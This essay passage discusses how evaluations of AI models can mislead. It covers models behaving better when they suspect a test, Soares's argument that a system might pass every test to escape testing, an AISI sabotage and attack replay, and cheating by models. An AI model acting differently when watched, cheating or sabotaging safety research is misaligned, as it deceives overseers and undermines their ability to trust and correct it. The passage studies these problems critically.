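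Some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test, since the newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested. Soares warned in 2015 that a system which knows its operators disapprove of its preferences might pass every test, because passing is the only way to get out of testing and pursue its real goals. The measured rate can mislead even if a model has no such plan. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs that it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the measured rate is 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 80% of runs, the measured rate falls to 2%, although its behavior outside the tests hasn't changed.

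AISI acknowledged this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to do so spontaneously, which AISI called its most encouraging finding. But AISI couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about people also applies to AI models. A model may rarely cheat because it is averse to cheating, or because it aims to finish the task and expects to be caught, and its record fits both explanations. Frequent cheating doesn't establish a model's motives either, since AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive. A model could cheat from a habit that training reinforced, without having any lasting goal that conflicts with what people want.

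Experimenters can still learn what a model's conduct depends on by changing one fact at a time, as they did by moving the coin in CoinRun. AISI's replay varied the identity of the target. If concern for real people had been restraining the model, telling it that the target was real should have made attacks rarer. It didn't, which is evidence against that kind of restraint in that situation, provided the model believed what it was told. Such tests are more informative when researchers can also inspect the concepts inside the network, which may show whether the model represented the harm or suspected a test.

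Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the 2023 discussion, thought that current language models do care about people's preferences. He was unsure whether powerful AIs would do so robustly, including when they optimise much harder or act alone for a long time. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist manipulative prompts without relying on separate filters. Resistance to such prompts is a more useful standard than whether a model "really" cares, because researchers can test it.

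A model's behavior on small tasks is only partial evidence about this kind of robustness. The report that Cawley covers warns that cheating when little is at stake points to larger problems when more is. That inference is reasonable for a model that cheats in half of its runs. Honesty on small tasks is weaker evidence of honesty on large ones, because testers can't safely give a model the power that would make breaking the rules most rewarding.
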